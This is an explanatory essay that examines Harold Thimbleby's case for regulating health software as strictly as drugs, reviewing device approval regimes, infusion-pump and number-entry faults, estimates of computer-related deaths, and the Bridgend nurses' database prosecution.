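# Harold Thimbleby's case for regulating health IT as strictly as drugs

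## What Thimbleby argues, and how drugs, aircraft and health software are approved

Harold Thimbleby (born 1955) is a British computer scientist and emeritus professor at Swansea University. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use programmed machines and how the design of those machines causes or prevents mistakes. He has applied it to hospitals since the early 2000s. He argues that health IT (any computer system used in care, from patient records and prescribing systems to phone apps and the software inside bedside devices) reaches patients on much weaker evidence than a medicine or an airliner needs, and that this harms patients. He is expert adviser to the Royal College of Physicians' Health Informatics Unit, according to the college's *Free seminar* (2018), and has advised the MHRA, the UK agency that regulates medicines and medical devices.

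Thimbleby became interested in the subject because of an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. According to *Professor Harold Thimbleby*, which Mori (2023) recorded for the Archives of IT, a master's student at University College London was in intensive care after a road accident, and someone had stuck a note on a pump by the bed that read "Don't press this button". Thimbleby bought one of these pumps with grant money and listed about thirty problems with it. One was a timeout. A nurse who wanted 25 millilitres per hour might type 2, hesitate for about five seconds, and then type 5. The pump would have dropped the 2 and would deliver 5 millilitres per hour. Thimbleby counts this as a bug, a word he uses for any fault in a program or its design, including one that lets a user's slip pass without warning.

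He wondered whether the timeout had some clinical purpose he had missed, so he put on scrubs and watched six major operations. Something digital went wrong in all six. In one, the ventilator crashed while it was breathing for a paralysed patient. The anaesthetist restarted it and re-entered the patient's details. When Thimbleby asked whether he would report it, the anaesthetist answered that the patient was all right. We can't get a usable failure rate from six operations watched by one visitor and retold about twenty years later. But the ventilator crash helps explain why Thimbleby distrusts the official record, since a skilled team had dealt with the fault and saw no reason to write it down.

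### From gadgets to hospital purchasing

Thimbleby's article "Trust me, I'm a computer?", published in the *Future Healthcare Journal* in 2017, links enthusiasm for consumer gadgets to poor buying decisions in hospitals. In a 2018 reading list for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he described its subject as "the psychology of IT misdirection". He explains the steps of the argument in interviews and later writing.

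Hospitals cannot start from nothing and computerise everything they do, as firms like Amazon and Apple did. *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (Thomas and Thimbleby, 2018), the notes to a public lecture at Gresham College in London, where Martyn Thomas was professor of information technology, points out that the success of such firms gives the impression that computers make any business efficient. Hospital departments grew up with their own procedures and even their own terminology, which mattered little until networked computers required them all to use words in the same way. People who are delighted with their phones see little of this, and conclude that hospitals need newer computers. Thimbleby says in the interview with Mori that a hospital which computerises a muddle is "just making the mess go faster", and that it needs better computers rather than newer ones.

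Even a hospital that wanted the safer product would struggle to find it. Thomas and Thimbleby argue that hospitals do not know what bugs their systems have, so suppliers sell features, whose benefits are obvious, and have little reason to spend money on dependability, which buyers cannot measure. If everyone assumes the computer is perfect when something goes wrong on a ward, they will blame the nurse or doctor who was using it, and the hospital never has to question what it bought.

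In his book *Fix IT* (2021), Thimbleby called the first part of this chain "cat thinking", which means letting the pleasure a technology gives replace a judgement of whether it is safe. He explained the name in ICT&health's *Digital health is exciting, but it also has life-threatening bugs* (2022). When his cat purrs, the purring releases hormones, he feels happy, and at that point "rigorous thinking is irrelevant". He thinks a lot of technology is designed to have the same effect, because products that make people happy sell. He has had this suspicion since the late 1970s, when he joined a London laboratory that was building "the office of the future". People there were excited about windows and mice, but he could find no argument, apart from the excitement, that any of it would change offices. His colleagues turned out to be right about offices, and excitement is not evidence against a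 technology, even though it is poor evidence for one.

The interviewer fairly objected that healthcare looks like a conservative, heavily regulated sector that lags behind others in going digital. Thimbleby replied that healthcare regulates conventional treatment such as drugs rigorously but hardly pays attention to digital safety. His reply doesn't address the lag. The lecture notes mention that the NHS is the world's largest buyer of fax machines, which hardly suggests an organisation too eager for new technology. Cat thinking may well describe how some managers and ministers choose, but Thimbleby supports it with stories, and his case does not really depend on it. His argument about invisible bugs is stronger. If buyers cannot tell a safe pump from a dangerous one, even a careful purchasing committee will still buy dangerous pumps, so somebody with access to the evidence has to check them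 first, as already happens with medicines.

### What the drug comparison asks for

In his June 2018 article for BCS, Thimbleby wrote that taking a drug from the laboratory to approval can take 15 years, and asked why there was a rush to install computer systems that nobody had rigorously developed or tested. His example was blockchain, a then-fashionable kind of database shared by many computers. He argued that anyone who invents a new blockchain for healthcare should develop it "at least as carefully as a drug" and, if the trials succeed, "maybe start using it in 2033".

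Thimbleby asks for health software to be regulated as rigorously as drugs, but he leaves the procedure open. The 2033 date is only 2018 plus 15. Holding a program back until then would be a strange policy, because the program would be obsolete on its first day. Thomas and Thimbleby already complain that makers put off-the-shelf software with a life of three to seven years into devices that should last more than fifteen. His proposals later in the same article look nothing like a drug licence. He asks for regulation that requires "appropriate evidence" that health software is dependable and brings patients benefits worth the cost. He also wants software safety processes from aviation, licences for the programmers of safety-critical systems, and a technical body to examine incidents. The lecture notes, from the same year, call randomised trials of hospital computer systems "effectively impossible".

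That phrase about evidence combines two demands from different industries. Drug regulators ask whether a product does patients any good. Aviation regulators ask something closer to whether a system is dependable, meaning that it does what its designers intended every time. A prescribing system could meet either demand without meeting the other.

### How drugs and aircraft get approved

A company with a promising compound first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, and needs official permission before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials, in perhaps a few hundred patients, look for side effects and for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 trials enrol hundreds or thousands of patients. They are usually randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute differences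 in outcome to the drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Before licensing a drug, the regulator reviews the whole file and can inspect the factory and the trial sites. The licence covers only stated uses.

Monitoring continues after that, because a trial of three thousand people will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand. In the UK, doctors and patients report suspected reactions through the Yellow Card scheme, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug. The government set up the scheme in 1964 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it. Thimbleby has this history in mind when he warns in the BCS article that health IT should not wait for a disaster on that scale.

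Aviation could not use the same method, because no trial can demonstrate the reliability that regulators look for. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, they want odds of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software certification therefore concentrates on how the manufacturer built the software. Manufacturers develop and check software for civil aircraft under a standard called DO-178C. They first work out what a failure could do to the aircraft and use that to assign the software to one of five levels. At the top level they must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with a check by someone independent of the developer. For example, they must be able to trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised all of it. The regulator, in the US the Federal Aviation Administration, reviews that evidence before the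 aircraft type can carry passengers.

When an aircraft crashes, an international convention requires an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability. In Britain, they work for the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is separate from the police and the aviation regulator. The branch publishes its findings, along with recommendations to manufacturers, airlines and regulators.

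Aviation is still fallible. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. These failures are a problem for anyone who holds up aviation as the model for hospitals. The response supports Thimbleby's case better, because regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet, in the US for twenty months, while Boeing corrected the software.

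### The American route: 510(k)

Thimbleby criticises device approval in most detail in his lecture notes with Thomas. His complaints about the US centre on a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. It lets a maker sell a new device by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market the same way, in a chain going back to products that were on sale before modern US device law began in 1976 and that nobody had ever assessed for safety. Infusion pumps generally take this route.

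One of Thomas and Thimbleby's two criticisms is that the FDA does no testing of its own before a product goes on sale. They quote the agency's statement that testing is "the responsibility of the medical product manufacturer". This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because "medical product" includes medicines, and drug companies also run and pay for their own trials. Drugs and pumps differ in the evidence the company must provide. The maker of a new drug has to show that it works in patients, while the maker of a pump cleared through 510(k) mostly has to show that the pump resembles another one.

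The other criticism is better supported. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the 510(k) process, which was then 35 years old. According to Thomas and Thimbleby's summary, the committee found the process ineffective in assuring safety or clinical effectiveness. It also found the FDA's guidance on software validation "insufficient for preventing serious software-based device failures", and recommended that the agency replace the 510(k) process altogether.

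The FDA kept 510(k), which in late 2026 is still the main American route to market for devices of moderate risk, and makers still do the testing. According to the lecture notes, the agency was considering radical changes for software. Its best-known experiment, a pilot scheme to vet software companies instead of individual products, ended in 2022, and the agency concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to go further. Regulation did get stricter in some areas. Since 2014 the FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps, through guidance, for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the pump is safe enough for its stated use. Since 2023 the law has required makers of new connected devices to list their software components and to have a plan for finding and patching security holes. Thomas and Thimbleby had complained of hidden services with default passwords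 and of devices that stay in use for a decade or more after support ends. The law now largely addresses that complaint for new American devices, but hospitals still use old ones.

For software outside a device, the US has instead loosened its rules. A law of December 2016 took most patient-record systems, and some programs that advise doctors, out of the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review them. In January 2026 the agency issued guidance that lets more advisory software go without review. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI tools that do count as devices, nearly all through 510(k), the same route that pumps take. A maker can now also get a plan of future changes approved in advance, which lets it update the AI within set limits without a new application.

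### The European route: CE marks

A CE mark is a maker's declaration that its product meets European requirements. In 2018 Thomas and Thimbleby objected that makers assessed their own algorithms and programmed devices, so a team that had overlooked a bug might also certify the software as safe. Thimbleby told BCS readers that CE marks are easy to get and have "no robust process" behind them.

This was right about a great deal of health software but wrong about infusion pumps, his favourite example. Under the directive then in force, makers could certify many apps and calculators themselves, but infusion pumps fell into a higher class, and their makers needed approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority appoints to check devices. The same passage of the lecture notes also complains that outside assessors read documentation but did not analyse source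 code or use software tools to verify it, and that complaint does hold for pumps.

European law has since answered most of the objection to self-assessment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body. It falls into class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could kill. Makers of simpler software can still certify it themselves. Products that makers certified themselves under the old rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions and their design does not change significantly. When Thimbleby told ICT&health in January 2022 that health software is unsafe because "nobody checks it", he was exaggerating, at least for the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing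 the rules, including the classification of some software, so the stricter requirements may not last.

AI medical devices in the EU are also covered by the AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and its maker will have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. As of late 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to makers of medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

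### Britain after Brexit

The UK was still in the EU when Thimbleby wrote in 2018, and since leaving it has changed its approval rules less than the EU has. Northern Ireland follows the new EU regulation. Great Britain kept its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which are based on the older European directives. Under them, makers could still certify much stand-alone software themselves in early 2026, although the government had announced in 2022 that it would move such software into higher risk classes. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a product that has passed the stricter European check can be sold alongside one whose maker has declared it safe. Thimbleby's complaint on this point still largely applies in Great Britain.

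Monitoring has improved more. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had clearer duties to track them in use and tighter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These changes go some way towards the duty Thimbleby described to Mori for manufacturers in a perfect world, where every pump would log its malfunctions and the maker would know about them.

The British rules for AI in healthcare were under review at the start of 2026. The MHRA announced a national commission on the subject in September 2025 and called for evidence the following January. In its response, the patient-safety organisation Patient Safety Learning (2026) argued that the existing rules suit traditional devices, from surgical instruments to scanners, but fit badly with products that change after they go on sale. An AI system may work well in one hospital and fail in a more complex one, or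 behave differently after an upgrade, and the group wanted reassessment when that happens. It also asked who regulates tools that affect patients' safety but fall outside the definition of a medical device. The NHS has its own safety standards for health IT, also under review, but the group considered the question unresolved.

One of the 2018 complaints still applies in all three jurisdictions. Thomas and Thimbleby argued that nobody can justify high confidence in software mainly by testing it, because tests cover only a few of the situations a program will meet. Developers can instead write programs in a way that provides strong evidence of correctness, partly by mathematical means. According to the lecture notes, few device makers worked this way and no regulator required it. No regulator requires it now. A maker in London, Berlin or Boston has to document how it developed and tested its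 software and managed the risks, but it can meet all of those requirements without proving anything about the program itself.

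## How software faults harm patients, and how many

The death that Thomas and Thimbleby work through in most detail involved an infusion pump that did exactly what a nurse had set it to do. On 31 July 2006 the nurse, at a Canadian cancer clinic, was preparing a 43-year-old woman's treatment. The prescription was 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, over 4 days. Each millilitre in the bag contained 45.57 mg, and the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour, so the sum was:

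5,250 ÷ 4 ÷ 24 ÷ 45.57 = 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. A second nurse checked the calculation and agreed. The pump emptied the bag in about four hours, and the woman died three weeks later.

Thomas and Thimbleby suggest how two people could have reached the same wrong answer. Perhaps one forgot the 24 and the other missed the last ÷ key. Someone who types 45.57, misses the key and carries on with 24 has typed 45.5724, and most calculators accept that without complaint. The two slips give 28.802 and 28.800, which look like confirmation of each other. (The lecture notes mistype the concentration as 45.45 at this point and carry the error through, which rather supports their view that people don't notice such slips.)

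The explanation is ingenious but wrong. ISMP Canada, a non-profit that studies medication errors, drew on interviews with the staff for its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007). The first nurse used a calculator on the computer and skipped a step. The second couldn't find a calculator and did the calculation mentally and on scrap paper. The pharmacy's label probably did more to mislead them. It showed the amount per 24 hours, 28.8 mL, more prominently than the hourly rate, so the wrong answer matched a number on the bag.

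A calculator with separate fields for the dose, duration and concentration could have done the conversion to hours itself. The pump could also have calculated how long the infusion would last, but its review screen only repeated the settings. A 130 mL bag at 28.8 mL per hour lasts four and a half hours, and a nurse who saw that figure beside an order for four days would have had a good chance of stopping. A general limit on the infusion rate would have been less useful, because 28.8 mL per hour was an ordinary rate for other drugs in the clinic. The pump needed a limit specific to fluorouracil, but it had no drug-specific limits.

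ISMP Canada identified 16 causes, including the label, a busy unit and a nurse who had never given this treatment before. It also found seven similar overdoses elsewhere, all fatal. This death counts as involving a computer under Thimbleby's broad definition of a bug, but not under one limited to programs that malfunction. Faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, helped cause massive and sometimes fatal overdoses between 1985 and 1987, which would count under either definition.

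### Typing a number

Much of Thimbleby's own research concerns a smaller step, entering the number into the device. People using a numeric keypad look mostly at the keys, whereas those who hold down a button to raise or lower the number watch the display and are more likely to notice a wrong number. Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2011) compared the two methods in *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* and found the up/down buttons more accurate. Thomas and Thimbleby say that these buttons lead to about half as many unnoticed errors as keypads, and infer that poor design causes about half of the harm that follows keypad use.

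The team's next experiment doesn't support that figure. In *A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces*, Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2013) had 33 students use each of five interface designs to copy 20 numbers taken from the logs of hospital syringe pumps.

| Design | Unnoticed errors in 660 entries | Wrong by more than a factor of 2 | Average seconds per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric keypad | 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
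| Chevrons (buttons raise or lower the whole number) | 11 | 1 | 16.4 |
| Up-down (a pair of buttons for each digit) | 16 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Dial | 21 | 5 | 10.7 |
| Five-key (arrows choose a digit and change it) | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

The paper's error totals vary slightly between tables, but the ranking of the designs stays the same. The chevrons, which are the closest match to the up/down keys in the lecture notes, produced nearly three times as many unnoticed errors as the keypad. However, the only statistically significant difference was between the five-key design and the dial, so the study isn't good evidence for keypads. It does suggest that keypad errors are large. The participants were students copying numbers from a laptop, so nurses who use the same pump every day might do better, or might pay less attention.

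Thomas and Thimbleby say that manufacturers rarely program the five-key design correctly, though it otherwise seems the best one to buy. On a Zimed syringe driver, a user who wants to enter 0.01 would naturally try to move the cursor right and then press "up". But the cursor jumps round to the hundreds column, so the driver shows 100.0, 10,000 times the intended value, without warning.

Serious typing slips are so rare that an experiment would need a huge number of volunteers to measure them, so Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, simulated the typing. They took numbers from 0.01 to 99.99, introduced wrong key presses, and calculated how often a device would act on a number at least ten times too big or too small. Then they repeated the calculation for a device that rejects badly formed numbers, such as 1.2.3 or a number that ends in a decimal point. Real devices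 tend to accept such numbers and interpret them in different ways. If someone enters 1.2.3, one Graseby pump reads it as 1.3, another as 1.2, and a Casio calculator as 1.23.

Refusing such numbers roughly halved the tenfold errors under three separate methods of calculation. The size of the benefit depends on how often people end an entry too early compared with how often they enter a wrong digit or point, a ratio that Thimbleby and Cairns had to assume because they had no data on it. The check blocks a little over half of the tenfold errors if early endings are ten times as common as the other slips, and about a third if they are half as common. It also can't catch a wrong number that is properly formed. The paper describes a patient who died after a pump was set to 68 mL per hour instead of 6.8, an error the check would miss because 68 is a valid number. Investigators found that the decimal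 point key needed a harder press than the digits.

Thimbleby and Cairns (2017), in *Interactive numerals*, explained why devices handle mistyped numbers badly. They analysed designs and ran no new experiment. Many programs store a half-typed entry as a number. A number can't have two decimal points, so these programs silently drop the second one. Suppose someone entering 0.5 on a calculator types 0 and then two decimal points, notices the mistake, and presses delete. The calculator deletes the only point it had kept, so typing 5 gives 5 instead of 0.5. The remedy is to store the keystrokes as text until the user has finished.

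The paper also says that users fail to notice nearly 4% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 keypad result (4 in 660, or 0.6%). The faults are easy to reproduce and inexpensive to avoid. Nobody knows how often they injure anyone, partly because device logs usually record the number the device acted on, not the keys somebody pressed.

### QRISK: a correct formula with the wrong data

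British GPs use QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years and decide whether to offer statins. Its developers had validated the formula and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. When Thimbleby and Cairns tried the web version in 2016, it accepted badly formed numbers and returned risk estimates that looked normal.

The developers had fixed this by 2018, but Thomas and Thimbleby found another fault. Pressing "reset" filled the form with the details of a white, non-smoking 64-year-old without diabetes and gave a risk of 12.3%. English guidance at the time recommended offering statins from 10%. A GP who pressed the button by accident could therefore have seen a result that justified treatment but wasn't based on the patient's details.

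The failure that affected the most patients emerged in 2016, when a GP record system was found to have been mixing up some of the 15 items of patient data that it passed automatically to QRISK. Journalists put the number of patients affected at up to 270,000. The formula was fine, but it had been validated on the assumption that its inputs were correct. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* that conventional testing of health software missed many errors that appear only when people use a system under real conditions.

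The 270,000 figure is a poor measure of harm. Many of those patients' scores will have changed too little to affect their treatment, and most people who wrongly go without a statin don't have a heart attack as a result. Once the mistake was discovered, it was possible to recalculate the scores and warn GPs whose patients' risk had changed significantly.

### What happened in hospitals

Thomas and Thimbleby rely on a 2005 study in *Pediatrics* by Han and colleagues for evidence of deaths on the wards. It covered children who were transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Before the hospital introduced a commercial computer system for ordering drugs and tests, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) afterwards. Staff could no longer order drugs while a child was on the way, and entering orders took them away from the bedside.

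Chance is an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed, and the second period lasted only five months. Other children's hospitals had different results. In 2006 a team at Seattle Children's Hospital, which had a system from the same supplier, reported that the death rate in intensive care went from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2010 a team at Stanford's children's hospital reported that the death rate across the hospital fell by about a fifth after it introduced computer ordering. That study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't prove that computer ordering saved lives. Thomas and Thimbleby cite neither study, but they concede that the Pittsburgh system may simply have been badly configured.

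The configuration and the way the hospital introduced the system probably explain much of the difference. If so, Han's study is evidence that computer systems can kill, but weaker evidence for checking products before sale, since a regulator examining only the software might have found little difference between Pittsburgh's and Seattle's.

A 2017 experiment isolates the effect of design better. It compared two electronic record systems for reconciling lists of a patient's medicines. Clinicians made over three times as many errors with one system as with the other, and twice as many clinicians made no errors with the better system. But the experiment tested only one task, and no patients could be harmed. The researchers didn't name the systems, so a hospital couldn't use the result to choose between them. Thomas and Thimbleby dismiss the study as "cargo cult" research for that reason. That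 seems harsh, because the result still shows how much design can matter.

A larger study, *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023), used tests from 2017 and 2018 in which 112 American hospitals entered dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients. The systems responded correctly to 67% of the orders on average, with individual hospitals ranging from 30% to 97%. They caught nearly every order for a drug that the patient was allergic to, but fewer than a third of those that were wrong for the patient's age. Each extra point that doctors gave their system on a five-point scale went with a test score only 1.1 percentage points higher. A missed alert doesn't necessarily injure the patient, since a pharmacist or nurse may still step in, and a paper chart would have given no alerts at all.

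### Where 880 deaths comes from

None of this gives a national death toll, so Thomas and Thimbleby estimated one. They started with a US figure of 440,000 deaths a year in which avoidable harm from hospital care is a factor. The UK has a fifth of the US population, so they scaled this down to 88,000. They then assumed that computers are involved in 1% of cases of such harm, and that these cases are as likely to be fatal as the rest, which gives 880 deaths a year in the UK.

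The 440,000 is at the high end of published estimates. It comes from a 2013 paper by John James, who combined four small reviews of American patients' records to get 210,000, then roughly doubled that to allow for errors the records wouldn't show. Thomas seems to have mixed up the two numbers at a press briefing. According to Pickover (2018), in *NHS computer problems could be to blame for ‘hundreds of deaths’*, Thomas said that hospital errors cause 8% of American deaths and that this would mean 88,000 deaths in the NHS. But 8% corresponds to the 210,000, which would give 42,000 for the NHS.

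Scaling by population assumes that British and American hospitals are equally dangerous, as the lecture notes acknowledge. The result looks too high, since it would be about a seventh of all deaths in the UK and nearly a third of those in hospital. The notes also give the 880 as a figure for England, but England's share would be about 750.

Reviews of English patient records give a much lower estimate of preventable deaths. In a 2012 study by Hogan and colleagues, doctors read the records of 1,000 patients who had died in ten hospitals and judged that 5.2% of the deaths were probably preventable, or about 12,000 a year across England. Their 2015 study of 34 hospitals put the share at 3.6%, which would be roughly 8,000. Reviewers can't see mistakes that nobody wrote down, but they would have to be missing more than four out of five preventable deaths to reconcile 12,000 with England's share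 of the 88,000.

The 1% is a guess, and Thomas and Thimbleby quote two studies of incident reports that show how little evidence there is for it. In one Australian state, 99 of 42,616 reports were computer-related, or 0.2%. In an American database of 176,409 medication errors, the share was almost 25%. Applied to 88,000 deaths, these percentages would give a range of 176 to 22,000 deaths. Neither is really suitable for this calculation, because both are shares of reports, most of which involve no death, and the American one covers only medication errors.

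| Starting figure | Assumed computer share | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 88,000 deaths (James's estimate, scaled to the UK) | 1% | 880 deaths |
| 10,800 deaths and serious harms (official NHS reports) | 1% | 108 deaths and serious harms |
| About 10,000 deaths and serious harms (the same reports, rounded) | 2% | 200 deaths and serious harms |
| About 12,000 deaths (English record review, 2012) | 1% | 120 deaths |
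| About 8,000 deaths (English record review, 2015) | 1% | 80 deaths |

Thimbleby and Thomas stated some of these figures more firmly when they repeated them. Thimbleby told reporters at the briefing that there were "100 to 900 computer-related deaths per year". The lower figure appears to be the 108, which Thomas described there as deaths and serious injuries. A month later, in *A Fire Code for Software?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Thomas (2018) wrote that the two had "very conservatively" calculated 200 dead or permanently injured each year. The lecture notes describe the 2% used in that calculation as a guess, though one believed to be too low.

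The English reviews are the best of these bases for an estimate, and with the 1% guess they suggest around a hundred deaths a year in England. The 0.2% and 25% shares would give a range from fewer than 20 to about 3,000, so the figure of a hundred deserves little weight. All these figures also leave out the patients whom computers save, for example by catching a dangerous prescription, and a hospital deciding whether to computerise needs to know the net effect.

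### Harm that hospitals have reported since

The most useful recent count covers only patient-record systems. For its May 2024 article *NHS computer issues linked to patient harm*, BBC News sent freedom of information requests to England's acute hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run general hospitals. According to UKAuthority's *Hospitals acknowledge risk to patients from IT problems*, 116 trusts replied, and 31 of them reported a total of 126 cases of serious harm linked to IT problems. Two trusts reported three deaths between them. BBC News also found that 200,000 medical letters had gone unsent.

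NHS England disputes the reported deaths, saying that two trusts, Dudley and Bradford, filled in their answers wrongly and should have reported none, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS IT systems problems linked with patient harm*. If that is right, the survey found no confirmed deaths. But it could not have tested the figure of 880, because it didn't cover infusion pumps and a trust can report only the harm that its staff have recognised as a computer problem.

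Individual cases are clearer evidence of harm. The law firm Leigh Day describes one reviewed by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body. A four-year-old received several wrong doses of a drug because a hospital's record system was set up to prescribe the adult strength, and this contributed to bleeding around her brain. BBC News reported in *IT failures causing patient deaths, says NHS safety body* that the head of that body has said computer failings turn up in virtually every one of its investigations. The body investigates cases where something has already gone wrong, so this doesn't show how often computer failings harm patients, but it does suggest that the few deaths hospitals attribute to their computers are an undercount.

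## How accidents involving computers are investigated and blamed

Hospitals may miss computer-related harm partly because a faulty device can leave a record that makes its user look responsible. When someone presses a key, two electrical contacts meet and usually bounce, perhaps 100 times in a millisecond, before they settle. The device has to treat this as one press. Software can do this more cheaply than extra electronics, but a programmer who gets it wrong may never find out. In his 2018 article for BCS, Thimbleby describes a case involving a pump made by Cardinal Health. A patient should have received oxytocin, a hormone that can start labour, at 36 mL per hour, but the 6 registered twice and the pump's rate became 366.

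Thimbleby worries about how an investigator would interpret the pump's log, which would show that the nurse had entered 366. Key bounce is hard to reproduce, and prosecutors who wanted to test the pump would probably send it to the manufacturer, which has an interest in finding nothing wrong. A nurse charged with manslaughter might accept a plea bargain. This scenario is hypothetical, since Thimbleby doesn't say that anyone blamed the nurse in the oxytocin case. The FDA sent Cardinal Health warning letters about key bounce and then issued a recall that affected 150,000 devices, and US marshals seized equipment worth $1.8 million. But a nurse investigated before the recall would have had little evidence to dispute the log.

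Thomas and Thimbleby mention Olivia Saldaña González, a radiotherapy worker in Panama who went to prison. Patients she treated in 2000 and 2001 received overdoses and died, and a court convicted her of manslaughter. The planning software had accepted details of the shielding in a form its makers hadn't intended and calculated treatment times that were far too long. The clinic also failed to check the results by hand, but only individual people went on trial. Thomas and Thimbleby prefer to call such events "use errors", because "user error" assumes that the user is at fault.

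### The Princess of Wales Hospital case

In 2015 Thimbleby was an expert witness for two nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, south Wales. Prosecutors accused them of inventing blood sugar readings on a stroke ward in 2012 and 2013, one nurse for six patients and the other for four. The judge, Tom Crowther, explained the evidence in an October 2015 ruling, which a law journal later published as *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017).

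Nurses on the ward tested a drop of blood with a handheld meter made by Abbott and wrote the result in the patient's paper notes. The meter also stored the reading and uploaded it when docked. Abbott's software sent readings that had the expected form to a database called PrecisionWeb and put the others in a reject folder. The prosecution found readings in the paper notes that were neither on the ward's meters nor in the database, and argued that the nurses had never done those tests.

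These two were part of a much larger investigation. Thimbleby (2018), in *Misunderstanding IT*, his case study of the affair, says the hospital disciplined about 70 nurses. Five faced prosecution, and three of them pleaded guilty. The figure of 70 is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Cybersecurity problems in a typical hospital (and probably in all of them)* (2017), puts the number under investigation at "over 50", while ITV News' *10 nurses suspended from scandal-hit health board* (2014) reported ten suspensions and three arrests at that stage.

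According to Thimbleby, the manufacturer argued that its products had CE marks, so any problems must be the nurses' fault. A CE mark could not show that this hospital's database was complete. Crowther doesn't mention this argument in the ruling, but does describe more specific evidence from Abbott. A company scientist had tested the meters and found that they stored and transferred readings accurately. The prosecution also pointed out that nobody had reported similar problems to the national databases. Thimbleby found published research describing the same problems with the same devices at other hospitals.

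Thimbleby first became suspicious because so many nurses seemed to have done the same thing. He thought a computer fault that affected all of them was more likely than a conspiracy. He suggests that investigators never had to choose between these explanations because they added suspects one at a time, and a seventieth suspect is not surprising when there are already sixty-nine.

More than a fifth of the database entries carried an error flag. Nurses were supposed to scan their badge and then the patient's barcode, but many scanned their badge twice, which was quicker and still produced a correct reading. They didn't know the hospital had set up the system to reject such readings. Thimbleby counted about 700 of these double scans, under a quarter of the nurse IDs in the database. The prosecution planned to use the double scans as evidence of bad character.

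During the trial the prosecution produced a disc that supposedly held the whole database, but it lacked the reject folder. The folder turned up in material that the prosecution had served early in the case and whose importance nobody had recognised. Thimbleby and Phillip Starling, an expert from the non-profit research agency ECRI, spent two days on it. It held 18,546 rejected tests, none of which matched the missing readings, but it was clearly incomplete. The number of accepted tests at the hospital followed the number of patients, with dips in August and on Christmas Day, but rejected tests disappeared for long periods and then came in bursts, some of them almost double the number of accepted tests. The experts agreed that the folder had lost a significant amount of data.

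An Abbott support specialist then gave evidence. He had come to the hospital in 2013 because PrecisionWeb was running on an underpowered server and needed regular reboots. While there, he moved rejected readings back into the main database and made the copy that the police later relied on. He kept no notes because he didn't know about any investigation.

Crowther excluded the database searches. A reading missing from the database might have gone into the reject folder and been lost from there, so its absence couldn't show a jury that a nurse had skipped the test. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the two nurses went free.

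Thimbleby's account goes further than the ruling. He writes that Abbott's engineer deleted the data, but Crowther made no such finding. Thimbleby also quotes, as the judge's own view, a passage in which Crowther was summarising the defence barrister's argument. The judge left the prosecution free to continue with the meters alone if it thought they held a complete record. Thimbleby had accepted that the meters were probably reliable, but his case study gives good reasons to doubt that their records were complete. Each meter stored about 2,000 readings, nurses had used some of them for nearly 5,000 tests, and the police had failed to seize at least two that had docked on the ward.

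The three guilty pleas fit Thimbleby's argument less well. According to BBC News' *Nurses jailed over faked results*, the court heard that one nurse had made 51 false entries, another 26 and the third 4, and that one patient who should have had a test every two hours went 26 hours without one. Crowther, the same judge, called it "clear-eyed and calculated deception", jailed two of them for eight and four months, and gave the third a community order. Their lawyers spoke of stress, pressure and cut corners, not faulty equipment, and none of the three changed their plea after the other trial collapsed. Nothing published suggests that these three were innocent people pushed into pleading guilty by computer evidence, though Thimbleby is right that this can happen.

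Thomas and Thimbleby write that 70 corrupt nurses are "far less plausible than a single corrupt database". The hospital seems to have had a corrupt database and at least three nurses who faked results, but it disciplined dozens of others. Thimbleby writes that after the trial, a hospital disciplinary hearing used the same database to conclude that one of them had skipped tests, because it needed less proof than a criminal court. But a lower standard of proof doesn't help if nobody knows how often the system lost the results of real tests.

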